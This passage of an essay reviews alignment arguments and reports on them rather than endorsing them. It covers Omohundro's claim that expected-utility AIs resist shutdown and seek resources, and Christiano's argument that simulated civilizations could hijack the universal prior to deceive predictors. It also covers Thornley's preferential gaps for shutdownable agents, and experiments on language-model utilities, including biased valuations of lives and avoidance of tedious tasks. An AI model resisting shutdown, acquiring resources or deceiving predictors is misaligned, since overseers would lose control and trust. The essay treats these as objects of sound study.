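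Mingard and colleagues point out a "qualitative similarity" between neural networks and Solomonoff induction, since both include every hypothesis and strongly favour simple ones. They suggest exploring the connection to the optimality results for Solomonoff induction. Sterkenburg replies that the finding about networks is interesting and possibly significant, but that calling their prior a stand-in for the universal one adds little. The networks' prior matches one popular compression method and suits the data that people usually train them on, but like every computable learner, the networks must do badly on some other data. Sterkenburg thinks the useful question is which data their bias suits.

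The experiment supports this reply. It used a prior measured on untrained networks to predict what trained networks would learn, so it passes the prediction test. The calculation did not need the universal prior or its guarantees. The similarity may still be a good source of ideas, but the evidence is for a particular simplicity bias in particular networks.

### Manipulating the prior

In 2016 the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that the universal prior might be "malign". Its hypotheses include programs that simulate whole universes, and intelligent beings inside some of these universes might try to control the predictions of anyone who used the prior.

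The argument starts from the difficulty of predicting something ordinary, such as a camera's signal. A program could simulate our universe from its physical laws and read off what the camera records. The laws might be short, but the program also has to specify which camera, on which planet, and how to turn its pictures into bits. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* makes a similar point with the Library of Babel, Jorge Luis Borges's imagined library of all possible books. A short program can print the whole library, but one that prints a particular book may have to be nearly as long as the book.

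Now suppose that a civilization in a different, simpler universe wants to influence ours. Its members simulate our universe, find the camera, and display its signal in some easily specified part of their own universe. A short program that simulates their universe and reads out that part will predict the camera's signal correctly. The program doesn't have to specify the camera, because the civilization has already found it. When an important decision depends on the prediction, the civilization can display something false.

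| Step in the argument | Does it rely on ignoring running time? |
|---|---|
| A short program simulates a simple universe until intelligent life evolves. | Yes. The program may need an astronomical number of steps before it prints anything useful. |
| The inhabitants simulate other universes to find people who use the prior. | Yes. This takes enormous computation but adds nothing to the program's length. |
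| Their program gets more weight than an honest one. | Yes, because the comparison counts only bits. |
| They predict accurately at first and deceive later. | No. The deception results from their choices, so it needs no extra code. |

*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) estimates how short such a program might be. Conway's Game of Life is a grid of cells that live or die according to how many neighbours they have, and people have written it in as few as six bytes. Xu allows eight more for a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life and two for reading out a cell, which makes 16 bytes, and suggests a range of 10 to 1,000. Specifying someone who is making an important decision with this particular prior might take a million bytes. These numbers are guesses, especially the eight bytes for intelligent life, but they show why a program that simulates another universe could in principle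 be shorter than a more direct one.

The loss bound doesn't exclude this. Suppose an honest program takes 500 bits and a manipulative one 450. They make the same predictions until the deception, so until then the manipulative program keeps 2^50 times the weight of the honest one, however much data comes in. When it makes a false prediction, the universal prior may lose about 50 bits on a single digit, well within the 500 bits that the bound allows. The bound limits the total loss but not its timing, and one badly wrong prediction could do serious harm if a great deal depends on it.

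Counting running time would change the comparison, but the effect depends on how we count it. If we divide each program's weight by the number of steps it takes, a program that runs for 10^100 steps loses only about 332 bits, and a program that simply simulates our universe would also be heavily penalized. A strict time limit would exclude both. The best hypotheses would then be shortcuts, such as statistical rules about what cameras usually see, and Christiano's argument would need the much stronger assumption that manipulators could evolve and find us within the limit. However, *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument* argues that the worry doesn't depend on Solomonoff induction. If so, penalizing slow programs might not remove it.

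Several objections apply even when programs aren't penalized for running time. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument*, objects that beings inside a computable program can't compute the uncomputable prior they are supposed to exploit. They might still reason about it roughly, as people do. Xu considers whether rival civilizations would cancel each other out, and answers that a single simple universe might dominate any given decision. Another objection is that the inhabitants evolve too late to control the easiest places to read from, such as a cell of the grid at the first step. Christiano answers that honest programs also have to read from awkward places, so manipulators are at no special disadvantage.

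Cole Wyeth, a researcher who defends AIXI against many other criticisms, used to reject the argument. Wyeth reasoned that if the universal prior gives serious weight to the possibility of being inside a simulation, then so should we, and there is no attack. *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* (2025) describes how Wyeth came to accept part of the argument after conversations at a conference. The universal prior doesn't assume that its data reach a computer or a brain. The data might just as well come from the inside of a star or a cloud of dust. An honest program therefore has to use bits to specify an observer who makes decisions. Manipulators care only about such observers, so a program that simulates them gets much of this specification without using extra bits. We know that anything making predictions about our universe is part of it, but the universal prior doesn't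 include that information.

Wyeth still has many reservations. The other universe would have to be simple, produce intelligent life fairly early, have a lot of computing power, and contain beings who care about influencing universes they can never visit. Even then, their program wouldn't start far ahead of the alternatives, and it would lose weight as important moments passed without any interference. Wyeth guesses that the prior probably isn't malign "in practice", and any robot we could build would have to use an approximation, which the argument may or may not cover. The argument applies most clearly to a learner with no limit on computation. For a learner with a time limit, someone would have to show that a program containing manipulators could run fast enough to be among its hypotheses.

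## Does avoiding loss require maximizing expected utility?

A learner with the universal prior would assign probabilities to what might happen, but it would still need a way to choose actions. The usual ideal is to maximize expected utility. Many AI alignment researchers have argued that any sufficiently capable AI will come close to this ideal, because an agent that departs from it can be tricked into giving up its resources.

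### What the theorem proves

The standard theorem, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out in the 1940s, concerns the four axioms that Beck and Jahn examined. Completeness and transitivity together require an agent to rank all its options consistently, with ties allowed. Independence requires that mixing two options with the same third one doesn't change which of the two is better. Continuity requires that if one option ranks between two others, some gamble on those two is equally good.

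Write A ≽ B if an agent likes A at least as much as B. The agent strictly prefers A if A ≽ B but not B ≽ A, and is indifferent if both hold. The theorem is that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms exactly when there is a utility function u such that

A ≽ B if and only if EU(A) ≥ EU(B),

where EU is the probability-weighted average of u. The zero and the unit of u are arbitrary, as they are for temperature.

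The textbook chapter *Preferences and Utility* shows how to derive utilities from choices. Suppose a diner prefers a banquet to a sandwich and a sandwich to no lunch. We offer a choice between the sandwich and a gamble that gives the banquet with probability p and no lunch otherwise, and raise p until the diner switches to the gamble. If that happens at 0.7, and we set the utility of the banquet to 1 and of no lunch to 0, the sandwich has a utility of 0.7. By independence, a 50% chance of a sandwich is as good as a 35% chance of a banquet.

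The theorem concerns the pattern of the diner's preferences, not the thinking behind them. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), the alignment researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines a hospital administrator who wants to save as many lives as possible on a fixed budget. If the administrator succeeds, some price per life must fit the purchases, at least when each purchase is small compared with the budget. Suppose the administrator accepts every option that costs less than $500,000 per life and rejects every option above $600,000, with nothing available in between. Prices of $510,000 and $590,000 both fit these choices. Yet the administrator may find it repugnant to put any price on a life, and may make the choices by rearranging the spending until no more lives can be saved.

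Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, separates the claim that advanced AI will calculate expected utilities from the weaker claim that it will act as if it did. The weaker claim, which resembles Friedman's "as if" defence in economics, is enough for predicting behaviour, but not for an engineer who hopes to find and edit a utility function inside the system.

### The argument from sure loss

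The argument about AI goes back to the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who claimed in *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (2007) that self-improving systems will converge on the design described by von Neumann's economics. He gave the reasoning briefly in a 2008 talk, later published as a transcript, *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009). Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will travel in circles and waste time and energy. Business rivals and competing species gain by finding such faults, so markets and evolution tend to remove the ones currently being exploited. An AI that can inspect and rewrite itself would go further and remove every fault it could find, "if it is not too expensive in terms of resources".

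Without that qualification, the argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. An agent that doesn't behave as an expected utility maximizer can be led into a sure loss.
2. Advanced AI will avoid sure losses.
3. So advanced AI will behave as an expected utility maximizer.

Omohundro then concluded that a robot that maximizes the number of chess games it wins will resist being switched off, since it can't win games while off, and will try to acquire more resources, since these help with almost any goal. He also expected AIs to write down their utility functions explicitly to protect them. *AI prediction case study 5*, an early critique, identifies this as a key assumption, and it goes well beyond what the theorem proves.

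Yudkowsky illustrates the first premise with pizza. Suppose you prefer onion to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. You are about to get a mushroom slice, and you pay a penny to have pineapple instead. You then accept free swaps to onion and back to mushroom, which leaves you where you started but a penny poorer. Philosophers call such a sequence of offers a *money pump*.

Violations of independence can cost money too. In Yudkowsky's version of a problem devised by Maurice Allais, most people prefer a guaranteed $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, but prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. If the utilities of $0, $1 million and $5 million are 0, x and 1, the first preference requires x > 0.9. The second requires 0.45 > 0.5x, so x < 0.9.

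Suppose a coin flip decides whether you get nothing or get to play for one of the large prizes. A switch determines which prize, and it is set to the certain million. Before the flip, that setting gives you a 50% chance of $1 million, so you pay a penny to move the switch to the riskier prize. If you win the flip, you would rather have the certain million, so you pay another penny to move the switch back. However the coin lands, you end up with less money than if you had left the switch alone.

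A person who foresaw the second payment could avoid this loss by refusing to make the first. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) therefore sets a higher standard. The agent must end up paying for something it could have kept for free, even though it knew in advance what decisions it would face. Philosophers are still looking for such cases. *Money Pumps for Agents Who Are Ambiguity Averse or Ambiguity Seeking* (2026), by Adam Elga and Johan Gustafsson, describes one for agents who care whether the odds of a bet are known.

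### Preferences with gaps

In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley objected that no theorem establishes the first premise, although alignment researchers had cited "coherence theorems" in support of it for about fifteen years. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem and a similar one by Savage connect certain axioms with a utility function, but neither involves losses. The betting argument against someone who is 75% confident of a claim and 30% confident of its denial does involve losses, but it restricts credences, not preferences. Abraham Wald's complete class theorem comes closest to establishing the premise. It shows that a strategy maximizes expected utility, for some assignment of probabilities, if no other strategy does better in some circumstances and at least as well in all the rest. But it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

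An agent's preferences can be incomplete even if it always chooses something when it has to. Suppose a tenant can't decide between a flat by the sea and a flat near friends. If the tenant were exactly indifferent, taking £1 a month off either rent would settle the choice. If even £10 doesn't settle it, the tenant has a *preferential gap*, neither preferring one flat nor being indifferent between them. *Choices without preferences* (2025), an article in *Psychological Review*, finds completeness uncompelling as a norm and psychologically implausible.

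Let A be the seaside flat, A− the same flat at £10 a month more, and B the flat near friends. The tenant strictly prefers A to A− but ranks neither of them against B. No utility function can represent these preferences. If A and B had equal utilities, and A− and B did too, then A and A− would also have equal utilities, even though the tenant prefers A.

The tenant can lose money. The tenant might swap A for B, since B is no worse, and then swap B for A−, since A− is no worse than B. The tenant would then be back in the seaside flat, paying £10 a month more.

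But the tenant doesn't have to make both swaps. For such cases, Thornley proposes never taking an option that is worse than one already passed up. A tenant who follows this rule will refuse A− after giving up A for B, and so stay near friends. This doesn't go against any of the tenant's preferences, because the tenant never preferred A− to B.

Thornley also argues that the rule will never require an agent to act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee its choices. Suppose the agent has passed up A and must now choose between X and Y. The rule could force the agent to act against its preferences only by excluding X, as worse than A, when the agent prefers X to Y. But then, by transitivity, Y would also be worse than A. Both remaining options would be worse than A, so an agent with foresight would have kept A.

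The rule handles surprises less well. If the flat near friends burns down and the landlord offers only A− or something even worse, the rule forbids both. The tenant can sensibly take A−, so the rule needs an exception. Thornley has since become less sure that we should assume advanced AI will know in advance which trades it will face.

Some critics reply that an agent that follows the rule will look more and more like one with complete preferences. After giving up A for B, the tenant acts as if B were better than A−, and each new choice may fill another gap in the tenant's preferences. This seems right, but how the gaps are filled depends on the order of the offers. A tenant who starts with B and has never been offered A may swap B for A−, while the one who gave up A will refuse the same swap. Fixed utilities for the three flats can't reproduce these two choices together with a willingness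 to go either way between A and B.

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, had earlier suggested treating an agent with gaps in its preferences as a committee of "subagents", each with its own utility function and a veto over trades. His reply, *Why Not Subagents?*, considers the argument that the members would make contracts with each other that fill the gaps. Suppose one possible trade gives the first member 10 units of utility and takes 1 from the second, while another does the reverse. The member who would lose vetoes each trade, so the committee rejects both. If each trade is equally likely to come up, both members gain by agreeing beforehand to accept whichever does, since each expects 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 1 = 4.5 units. The committee then acts, for these trades, as if it were maximizing the sum of its members' utilities.

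This gives agents with gaps in their preferences a reason to fill some of them, even though they would not otherwise suffer a sure loss. The committee that rejects every trade keeps what it has but misses a gain it could have expected. The size of that gain depends on which trades are likely to arise and whether the committee can make binding plans.

Other critics thought that Thornley had defined "coherence theorem" too narrowly. He reserves the term for theorems stating that any agent who can't be represented as maximizing expected utility is liable to choose a strategy that is worse than another available strategy in some respect and better in none. The critics use it for any theorem that derives some kind of consistency from avoiding some kind of self-defeating behaviour. The alignment researcher Rohin Shah gave a small example. Suppose an agent has a fixed price, which may be negative,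 for moving from any situation to any other, and never pays on balance to go round in a circle. If it would pay to move from situation A to B, and from B to C, then it must demand payment to move from C back to A, because otherwise the round trip would cost it money.

That is a theorem about coherence, but it assumes completeness by giving the agent a price for every move. Shah agrees, and thinks the dispute is mostly about how many of a theorem's conditions an informal summary ought to mention. Yudkowsky answered that when the agent doesn't rank two options, he could swap them in whichever direction completes a money pump. That would work on an agent with no rule about options it had turned down, but not on one that follows Thornley's rule. The critics have a fair point about the word, but Thornley seems right on the substance, since completeness is a large part of what the argument was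 supposed to establish.

Bales wants to model how AI will behave, not how it will decide, and he suspects that the money pump for completeness does succeed for that purpose. The gap he finds in the first premise concerns continuity. Suppose an AI would pay a penny to avoid a 1% risk of some disaster, and the same penny to avoid a one-in-a-billion risk or any smaller one. This violates continuity. The payments may look foolish, but they aren't a sure loss, because each one reduces the chance of the disaster. Bales notes that theorists can drop continuity and still have a formal model, or keep it and acknowledge that it is a simplification.

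### The price of consistency

The second premise, that advanced AI will avoid sure losses, seems more plausible than the first but is still open to doubt. Developers will put enormous effort into making AI competent, and being easy to exploit looks like incompetence. But Bales points out that some successful institutions are exploitable in this way. Company boards vote by majority, so their preferences can be cyclic, like those of the three voters in the earlier example. Boards survive in competitive markets anyway, presumably because few people can exploit them or because voting has other advantages.

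Consistent preferences also protect an agent from only a narrow range of losses. A money pump works only if someone knows the agent's preferences, wants to exploit them, and can make the right offers. Someone who wants an AI's money could instead lie to it, threaten it, or trade stocks with it while knowing more about the market, and an expected utility maximizer is vulnerable to all three.

Consistency also has disadvantages. The effort an agent puts into removing cycles from its preferences could instead go into learning more about the stock market, for example. Maximizing expected utility exactly is intractable unless the agent describes the world rather coarsely. Bales adds another disadvantage for an AI that designs its own successor. Suppose the AI prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and builds a successor that keeps the first two preferences but prefers A to C. The successor will pay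 to get A instead of C, even though its designer prefers C.

Yudkowsky accepts that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation. He argues that if a very powerful AI is incoherent only on problems that are too hard for it, people won't be able to detect the incoherence either, so it will look coherent to us. Bales reaches a similar but more cautious conclusion, that AI may come closer to maximizing expected utility in the situations it meets most often and where exploitation is a serious risk. An AI could still be quite inconsistent about things that nobody trades with it.

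Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, treats the argument as a claim about incentives. An agent that loses things it values has some reason to remove the inconsistency, and so do its designers. Consistent agents may also have an advantage when they compete with inconsistent ones. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), a summary page written mainly by Katja Grace, lists what must be true for this incentive to change an agent without outside help. The agent must be able to detect the inconsistency and change its own preferences, the likely loss must be large enough to matter, and the prospect of loss must motivate the agent to become consistent.

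Grace doesn't claim to know how strong this pressure is. Humans still make inconsistent choices in Allais's problem after hundreds of thousands of years, although software may be much easier to revise. One of her examples also shows that the pressure can be absent. She describes a creature that doesn't mind whether or not it trades ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one, and she guesses that it will settle on a price of about twelve. The creature has a gap in its preferences, since indifference would hold only at a single price. By Thornley's rule, it could keep the gap and lose nothing, as long as it remembered its past trades.

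### What the utilities are about

Shah argued that even if both premises were true, we could infer nothing from the conclusion about what an AI will do, because *any* behaviour maximizes some utility function. For example, a robot that lies on the floor and twitches maximizes expected utility if its utility function assigns 1 to doing exactly what it does after each possible history of the world, and 0 to doing anything else. Yet this robot is not the kind of agent Omohundro was worried about.

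The same device removes money pumps. Bales describes an agent that pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to swap the carrot for an apple. The agent's preferences need not be cyclic, because it may prefer a banana to an apple at one o'clock, a carrot to a banana at two, and an apple to a carrot at three. People often have preferences like these. Grace gives the example of someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home, without being money-pumped by the airline.

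*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* grants that Shah's argument is technically sound but argues that it misses a connection between coherence and having goals. Wentworth similarly argues that the theorems become trivial only if one chooses a trivial notion of outcome. We can always invent some quantity that a system uses efficiently, but most systems don't use money or energy efficiently, so learning that one does is informative. He expects such theorems to yield substantive, falsifiable claims even about a bacterium swimming in search of food.

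Yudkowsky's fruit example shows how specifying what counts as an outcome gives the theory content. Alice has 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then 1 orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples. She ends with 5 apples and 1 orange. If she cares only about how much fruit of each kind she ends up with, and wants more of it, she has thrown away 3 apples, whatever an orange is worth to her. If she also cares about the order of her trades, there may be nothing wrong with them.

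Shah accepts that the theorems have content once we specify which resources matter and assume that the agent has no preferences about how it uses them. He was criticizing the abstract argument, which assumes only that the AI is intelligent. Yudkowsky replies that a training process that rewards later results will penalize strategies that run in circles, so it won't leave an AI with an elaborate preference for circular histories. This argument is reasonable, and perhaps better than the original, but it relies more on facts about how people train AI than on the theorems.

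Grace objects to Shah on different grounds, arguing that a coherent description of behaviour doesn't make the agent coherent. She imagines two parked cars, each with a couple inside. One couple is enjoying a quiet chat, while the other can't agree whether to drive to the mountains or the sea. We should expect the second car to move once the couple settles the argument. Similarly, a twitching robot might have conflicting preferences, and if it can notice and resolve the conflict, it will probably stop twitching. She thinks the robot will usually end up with a more consistent version of its original preferences, which would make it better at satisfying them.

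That is plausible for an agent with conflicting preferences, but it requires us to know what an agent's preferences are apart from its behaviour, a notion Grace acknowledges is unclear. It also means giving up the "as if" reading, on which the theorem needed no claims about an agent's internal workings.

### Changing the assumptions

On the correction test, the ideal is a fairly good picture of consistent choice but a weaker prediction about AI. If we allow gaps in the agent's preferences, it can still avoid sure losses when it has a memory and enough foresight, but it no longer has a single utility function. If we assume that computation uses resources, we should expect an agent that is consistent where inconsistency would cause large losses. Nobody has a good measure of how far such an agent would be from the ideal. Wentworth wrote in 2024 that he knew of no theorems about approximate coherence,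 although a reader then sketched a simple one.

The argument fails the irrelevance test because its most important conclusion changes with the doubtful assumptions. Let A now stand for an AI's continuing to run, B for its being shut down, and A− for its continuing to run after giving something up to disable the off switch. An AI with complete preferences will usually prefer one of A− and B to the other, and if it prefers A−, it has a reason to make that sacrifice. An AI with a gap between them has no such reason. Thornley hopes to use gaps like this to build agents that let people shut them down. A gap alone wouldn't be enough, since the AI could still pick A− arbitrarily, but it shows that assuming completeness isn't harmless here. What counts as an outcome matters just as much, because an AI that cares only about performing a certain sequence of twitches need not care about acquiring resources.

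The result of the prediction test depends on whether the researcher restricts the utilities. If utilities can be assigned to whole histories, the theory fits every possible record of behaviour and predicts nothing. If they can be assigned only to lunches, the diner's switch at 70% predicts a preference for a 50% chance of a sandwich over a 30% chance of a banquet, and choosing the banquet gamble would refute this restricted theory. Allowing gaps in preferences makes the theory more realistic but harder to check. *Are People Maximizing an Incomplete Preference?* (Ribeiro and Cajueiro, 2025) shows that without completeness, testing whether a set of choices fits the theory becomes computationally hard when researchers can't choose which menus of options to observe. With an AI system, researchers often can choose the menus, so they can fit utilities to some of its choices and check them against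 others.

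## Expected utility measured in language models

Researchers can control the options they offer a language model far more closely than the options people face. They can ask a model the same question thousands of times, in any order and wording, without it remembering its earlier answers. Since 2025, several groups have used this control to test whether expected utility fits the behavior of AI systems.

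### Fitting utilities to paired choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They showed these events two at a time to 23 models, including GPT-4o, and asked each model to answer "A" or "B" to indicate which it would prefer. Because models don't always repeat their answers, the researchers asked about each pair several times and in both orders, and recorded how often the model chose each option.

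They then assumed that the utility of each outcome varies from one occasion to the next along a bell curve with average μ and variance σ². On this assumption, the chance that the model chooses x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²)),

where Φ(z) is the chance that a bell-curve quantity with average 0 and variance 1 falls below z. Suppose a parrot has an average utility of 2, a kayak 1 and an umbrella 0, each with a variance of 0.5. The model should then choose the parrot over the kayak 84% of the time, the kayak over the umbrella 84% of the time, and the parrot over the umbrella 98% of the time. If the variances are known, the first two figures determine the third, so the third can turn out to be wrong. With 500 outcomes there are 124,750 possible pairs but only 1,000 numbers to adjust, and haphazard choices would fit badly.

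As models became more capable, the fit improved steadily and preference cycles became rarer. A model that chose at random would produce cycles in a quarter of all triples, since two of the eight possible patterns of three choices are cycles. Mazeika and colleagues found cycles less than 1% of the time in the largest models. For the limit test, this suggests that more capable models come closer to the consistent ranking that the ideal requires.

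A consistent ranking isn't enough for expected utility, which also says how an agent values gambles. The diner's utilities came from choices about gambles, but these came from how reliably a model picked one sure outcome over another, so nothing guaranteed that an even chance of a parrot or an umbrella would have a utility near 1. In the more capable models, a gamble's utility was closer to the average of its outcomes' utilities. The same held when the models had to supply the probabilities themselves. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election was roughly the average of the utilities for individual candidates, weighted by the probability the model gave each. These results are a success on the prediction test.

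In a further test, the researchers asked open questions instead of offering two options. For example, they asked which painting a model would save from a fire at a particular museum, then checked whether its answer had the highest fitted utility. The largest models gave the highest-utility answer more than 60% of the time.

The forced choice between "A" and "B" hides gaps in a model's preferences, which mattered in the argument about sure losses. The tenant who couldn't rank the seaside flat against the one near friends would also have to give an answer. Mazeika and colleagues treat a model's growing decisiveness as a sign that its preferences are becoming complete, but call this only a proxy. A gap might appear as an even split between the two answers that persists when either option is slightly improved, and the bell-curve formula could represent such a split as a large variance. A model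 could have such gaps even if its preferences rarely form cycles.

Some of the fitted utilities were disturbing. GPT-4o's implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in language models "in a meaningful sense". How worrying these findings are depends on whether the utilities influence anything models do besides answering questions about preferences.

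### Choices that the model must carry out

Economists distrust answers to hypothetical questions because people who say they would buy something don't have to buy it. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) therefore made models carry out their choices. They tested 20 models from ten developers, ranging from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and including Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek R1.

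In one experiment, a model chose between a short version of a job and one twice as long, such as converting 20 or 40 temperatures to Celsius. In another, it chose which of two questions to answer; most of the questions came from the website Quora. In the last, it chose between two professional tasks from GDPval, a collection of work from 44 occupations. The researchers cut off the professional work after 300 tokens (words or parts of words) to save money, but the model had no information about this limit when it chose.

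The models had strong preferences: the gap between a model's most and least favoured types of question was typically over 600 points on the Elo scale used for chess ratings, so the model would pick the favoured type about 97% of the time. When offered a shorter and a longer version of a task, the models chose the shorter one more often if the work was tedious, like sorting words alphabetically, than if it was creative, like inventing metaphors, even when both kinds of task required the same amount of writing. The difference was larger in more capable models. Wang and colleagues doubt that developers deliberately trained models to avoid tedious work, since customers want models that will do it.

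More capable models again had fewer cycles. On the Quora questions, the correlation between capability and the logarithm of the cycle rate was −0.67. But some models, especially weaker ones, strongly tended to pick an option because of its position in the list, which alone can create cycles. When the researchers excluded the models with the strongest tendency, the correlation on the Quora questions weakened to −0.60, and the rank correlation was no longer statistically significant. For professional tasks, the correlation after the exclusion was −0.25, too weak to distinguish from no trend among 13 models.

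Wang and colleagues prefer the unfiltered figures, because a model with cycles is incoherent whatever causes them. This reasoning is right about the danger of sure loss, since a trader who controls the order of the options could exploit a model's habit of favouring the first one. It is less convincing about preferences, because a model that loses this habit has become better at reading lists and may have had equally consistent preferences all along. The filtered results give some support to the stronger claim for questions, but leave it open for professional work.

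### Which axioms hold

If a model's preferences contain few cycles, they are nearly transitive, but the utility theorem requires other properties too. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) tested 12 models for six properties by having them choose between financial portfolios. Each portfolio had an expected return and a standard deviation, which measures how far the actual return is likely to stray from the expected one. The model had to answer immediately with a single letter. For the seven models with public weights (from the Qwen 3, Gemma, Llama 3.1 and Ministral 3 families), they read the scores the network gave each letter before choosing. For the other five (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 4.5 Haiku, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite), they mostly asked the same questions repeatedly. A score of 1 for a property means that it always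 held.

| Property | What it required of the model | Range of scores |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Answer with one of the letters on offer | 0.758 to 1 |
| Monotonicity | Prefer a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk | 1 for every model |
| Continuity | Pass through indifference as a worse portfolio gradually becomes a better one | 1 for every model |
| Transitivity | Rank three portfolios without a cycle | 0.857 to 1 |
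| Reflexivity | Give two identical portfolios equal chances | 0 to 0.836 |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Keep the same odds between two portfolios when a clearly worse third one appears | 0.122 to 0.920 |

Both failures concern how the menu looks. When offered two identical portfolios, most models nearly always picked the same letter. Buchanan and Foster point out that this does no harm when the portfolios are identical. But the same habit could decide the choice between two nearly equal portfolios. Buchanan and Foster removed its effect from most of the other scores by presenting each menu in both orders and averaging the results, so the high transitivity scores include this correction.

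The last property in the table is different from the independence axiom, despite the similar name. The axiom is about mixing two gambles with the same third one. A score of 0.5 on a single comparison means that adding a useless third portfolio tripled the odds between the other two, or cut them to a third. The odds can change this much without changing which of the two a model ranks higher, and the rankings were fairly stable. The result therefore doesn't refute expected utility as an account of which option a model prefers. But the fitted strength of a preference on one menu poorly predicts its strength on another, which counts against the fitted model on the prediction test.

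Buchanan and Foster also fitted a utility formula to each model's choices:

V = m − β(s² + m²),

where m is the expected return in percent, s is the standard deviation, and a positive β means that the model dislikes risk. Every model had a positive β, from about 0.003 for Qwen 3 8B to 0.011 for Ministral 3 8B. Suppose one portfolio returns 8% with a standard deviation of 15%, and another returns 14% with a standard deviation of 35%. With β = 0.003 their values are 7.1 and 9.7, so the riskier one is better. With β = 0.011 they are 4.8 and −1.6, and the safer one is better. Two customers who asked different models the same question could end up with quite different savings.

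In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) directly tested the four axioms of the utility theorem on models that included Qwen 3, Llama 3.1 and Olmo 3. Models that wrote out their reasoning before answering broke the axioms less often than models that answered immediately. Some of the models can do either, so this is an unusually direct form of the limit test, in which the same system behaves more like the ideal when it gets more computation. When choosing between a sure sum and a gamble, models that didn't reason first often barely responded to the gamble's value. When Qwen 3 4B reasoned first, it switched sharply to the gamble when the gamble's average payoff exceeded the sure sum.

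However, the tests of continuity and independence were rather easy. The prompts told the model to maximize its money. One question about independence offered a 67% chance of $30 or a 67% chance of $20, with $10 otherwise in both cases. Anyone who prefers more money to less will pick the first option. Allais's problem, where people do violate independence, would have been a harder test. Passing the easier test shows that a model can follow an instruction and compare two numbers, but not that its own preferences satisfy independence. In later tasks without the instruction, the reasoning models still tended to maximize their average winnings, which is some evidence that their own preferences do satisfy it.

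That finding is also in tension with the risk aversion in the portfolio experiment. The tasks were different, so the results don't contradict each other, but a model's attitude to risk may depend on whether it reasons before answering. A prompt can change the attitude too. When Tak and colleagues told models to act as if they were mildly afraid, the models never gambled, however good the odds. Utilities fitted without that prompt would have predicted these choices badly.

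### Offering a model what it prefers

A person who cares more about saving a thousand lives than one should work harder when a thousand are at stake. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, looked for this effect in seven models: DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini, GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.5, MiMo V2.5 Pro, Qwen3.5 9B and Qwen3.6 Plus. They first fitted utilities to each model's choices between pairs of outcomes, much as Mazeika and colleagues had done. The outcomes were political policies and the rescue of various numbers of people or animals, identified by religion, country or species. The fitted utilities predicted choices well in the 5% of pairs left out of the fitting, with an average accuracy of 94.4% and at least 88.9% for every model and subject.

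Each model next wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical incidents and translations from Chinese. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. Two versions of the prompt differed only in this outcome, which came from the top third of the model's own ranking in one version and the bottom third in the other. A panel of three other language models then compared the two pieces without seeing which outcome the sponsor would fund.

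The piece written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the comparisons that had a winner, with a 95% confidence interval from 48.7% to 53.6%. More than half of the 8,400 comparisons were ties.

On its own, this could mean that the judges couldn't recognize better work, or that the models couldn't produce it. The other comparisons make both explanations unlikely.

| First version of the prompt | Second version | Wins for the first |
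|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome as the reward | Dispreferred outcome | 51.2% |
| Preferred outcome as the reward | Funding for care at a children's hospital | 48.6% |
| Strong instruction to try hard | No such instruction | 76.8% |
| "You are a world-class" writer | "You are a skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome as the reward | No reward | 40.5% |

The instruction to try hard also made the incident reports about 66 words longer on average, while the preferred reward made them less than two words longer, which is within the margin of error. A bigger difference in utility between the two rewards didn't reliably produce more wins. Letting the models reason before writing didn't help either, though Zhou and Ackerman tried this only with essays.

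An expected utility maximizer could produce the same null result if it has no reason to save effort. It would then do its best for any outcome it likes at all, including many in the bottom third of a ranking, where often the only difference is that fewer lives are saved. But an instruction could not draw more effort from a maximizer that was already doing its best. Since the instruction did improve the work, either the models could do better than they did for the rewards, or they learned from the instruction something about what judges like. The first explanation seems more natural, and it counts against the idea that the fitted utilities were acting as goals.

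The interval doesn't rule out a small effect, and the models had no particular reason to believe the sponsor. The promised outcomes did affect the models, whose work got worse when the outcomes were harmful. But Zhou and Ackerman had picked harmful outcomes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid, so the models could have reacted to the harmful subject without believing that the sponsor would keep its promise.

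Preferences might also affect what a model does without affecting how well it does it. Zhou and Ackerman cite a study by Katarina Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences matched their donation advice and their refusals, but had mixed or no effects on task performance. Zhou and Ackerman also didn't test the most advanced models then available, because of the cost. Their null result shows that a good fit to paired choices is weak evidence that the fitted utilities will motivate effort, but it doesn't show that language models have no goals.

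### Consistent errors and scattered errors

An agent that pursues the wrong goal competently should go wrong in the same direction each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used this idea to study coherence through mistakes. They divided a model's average squared error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

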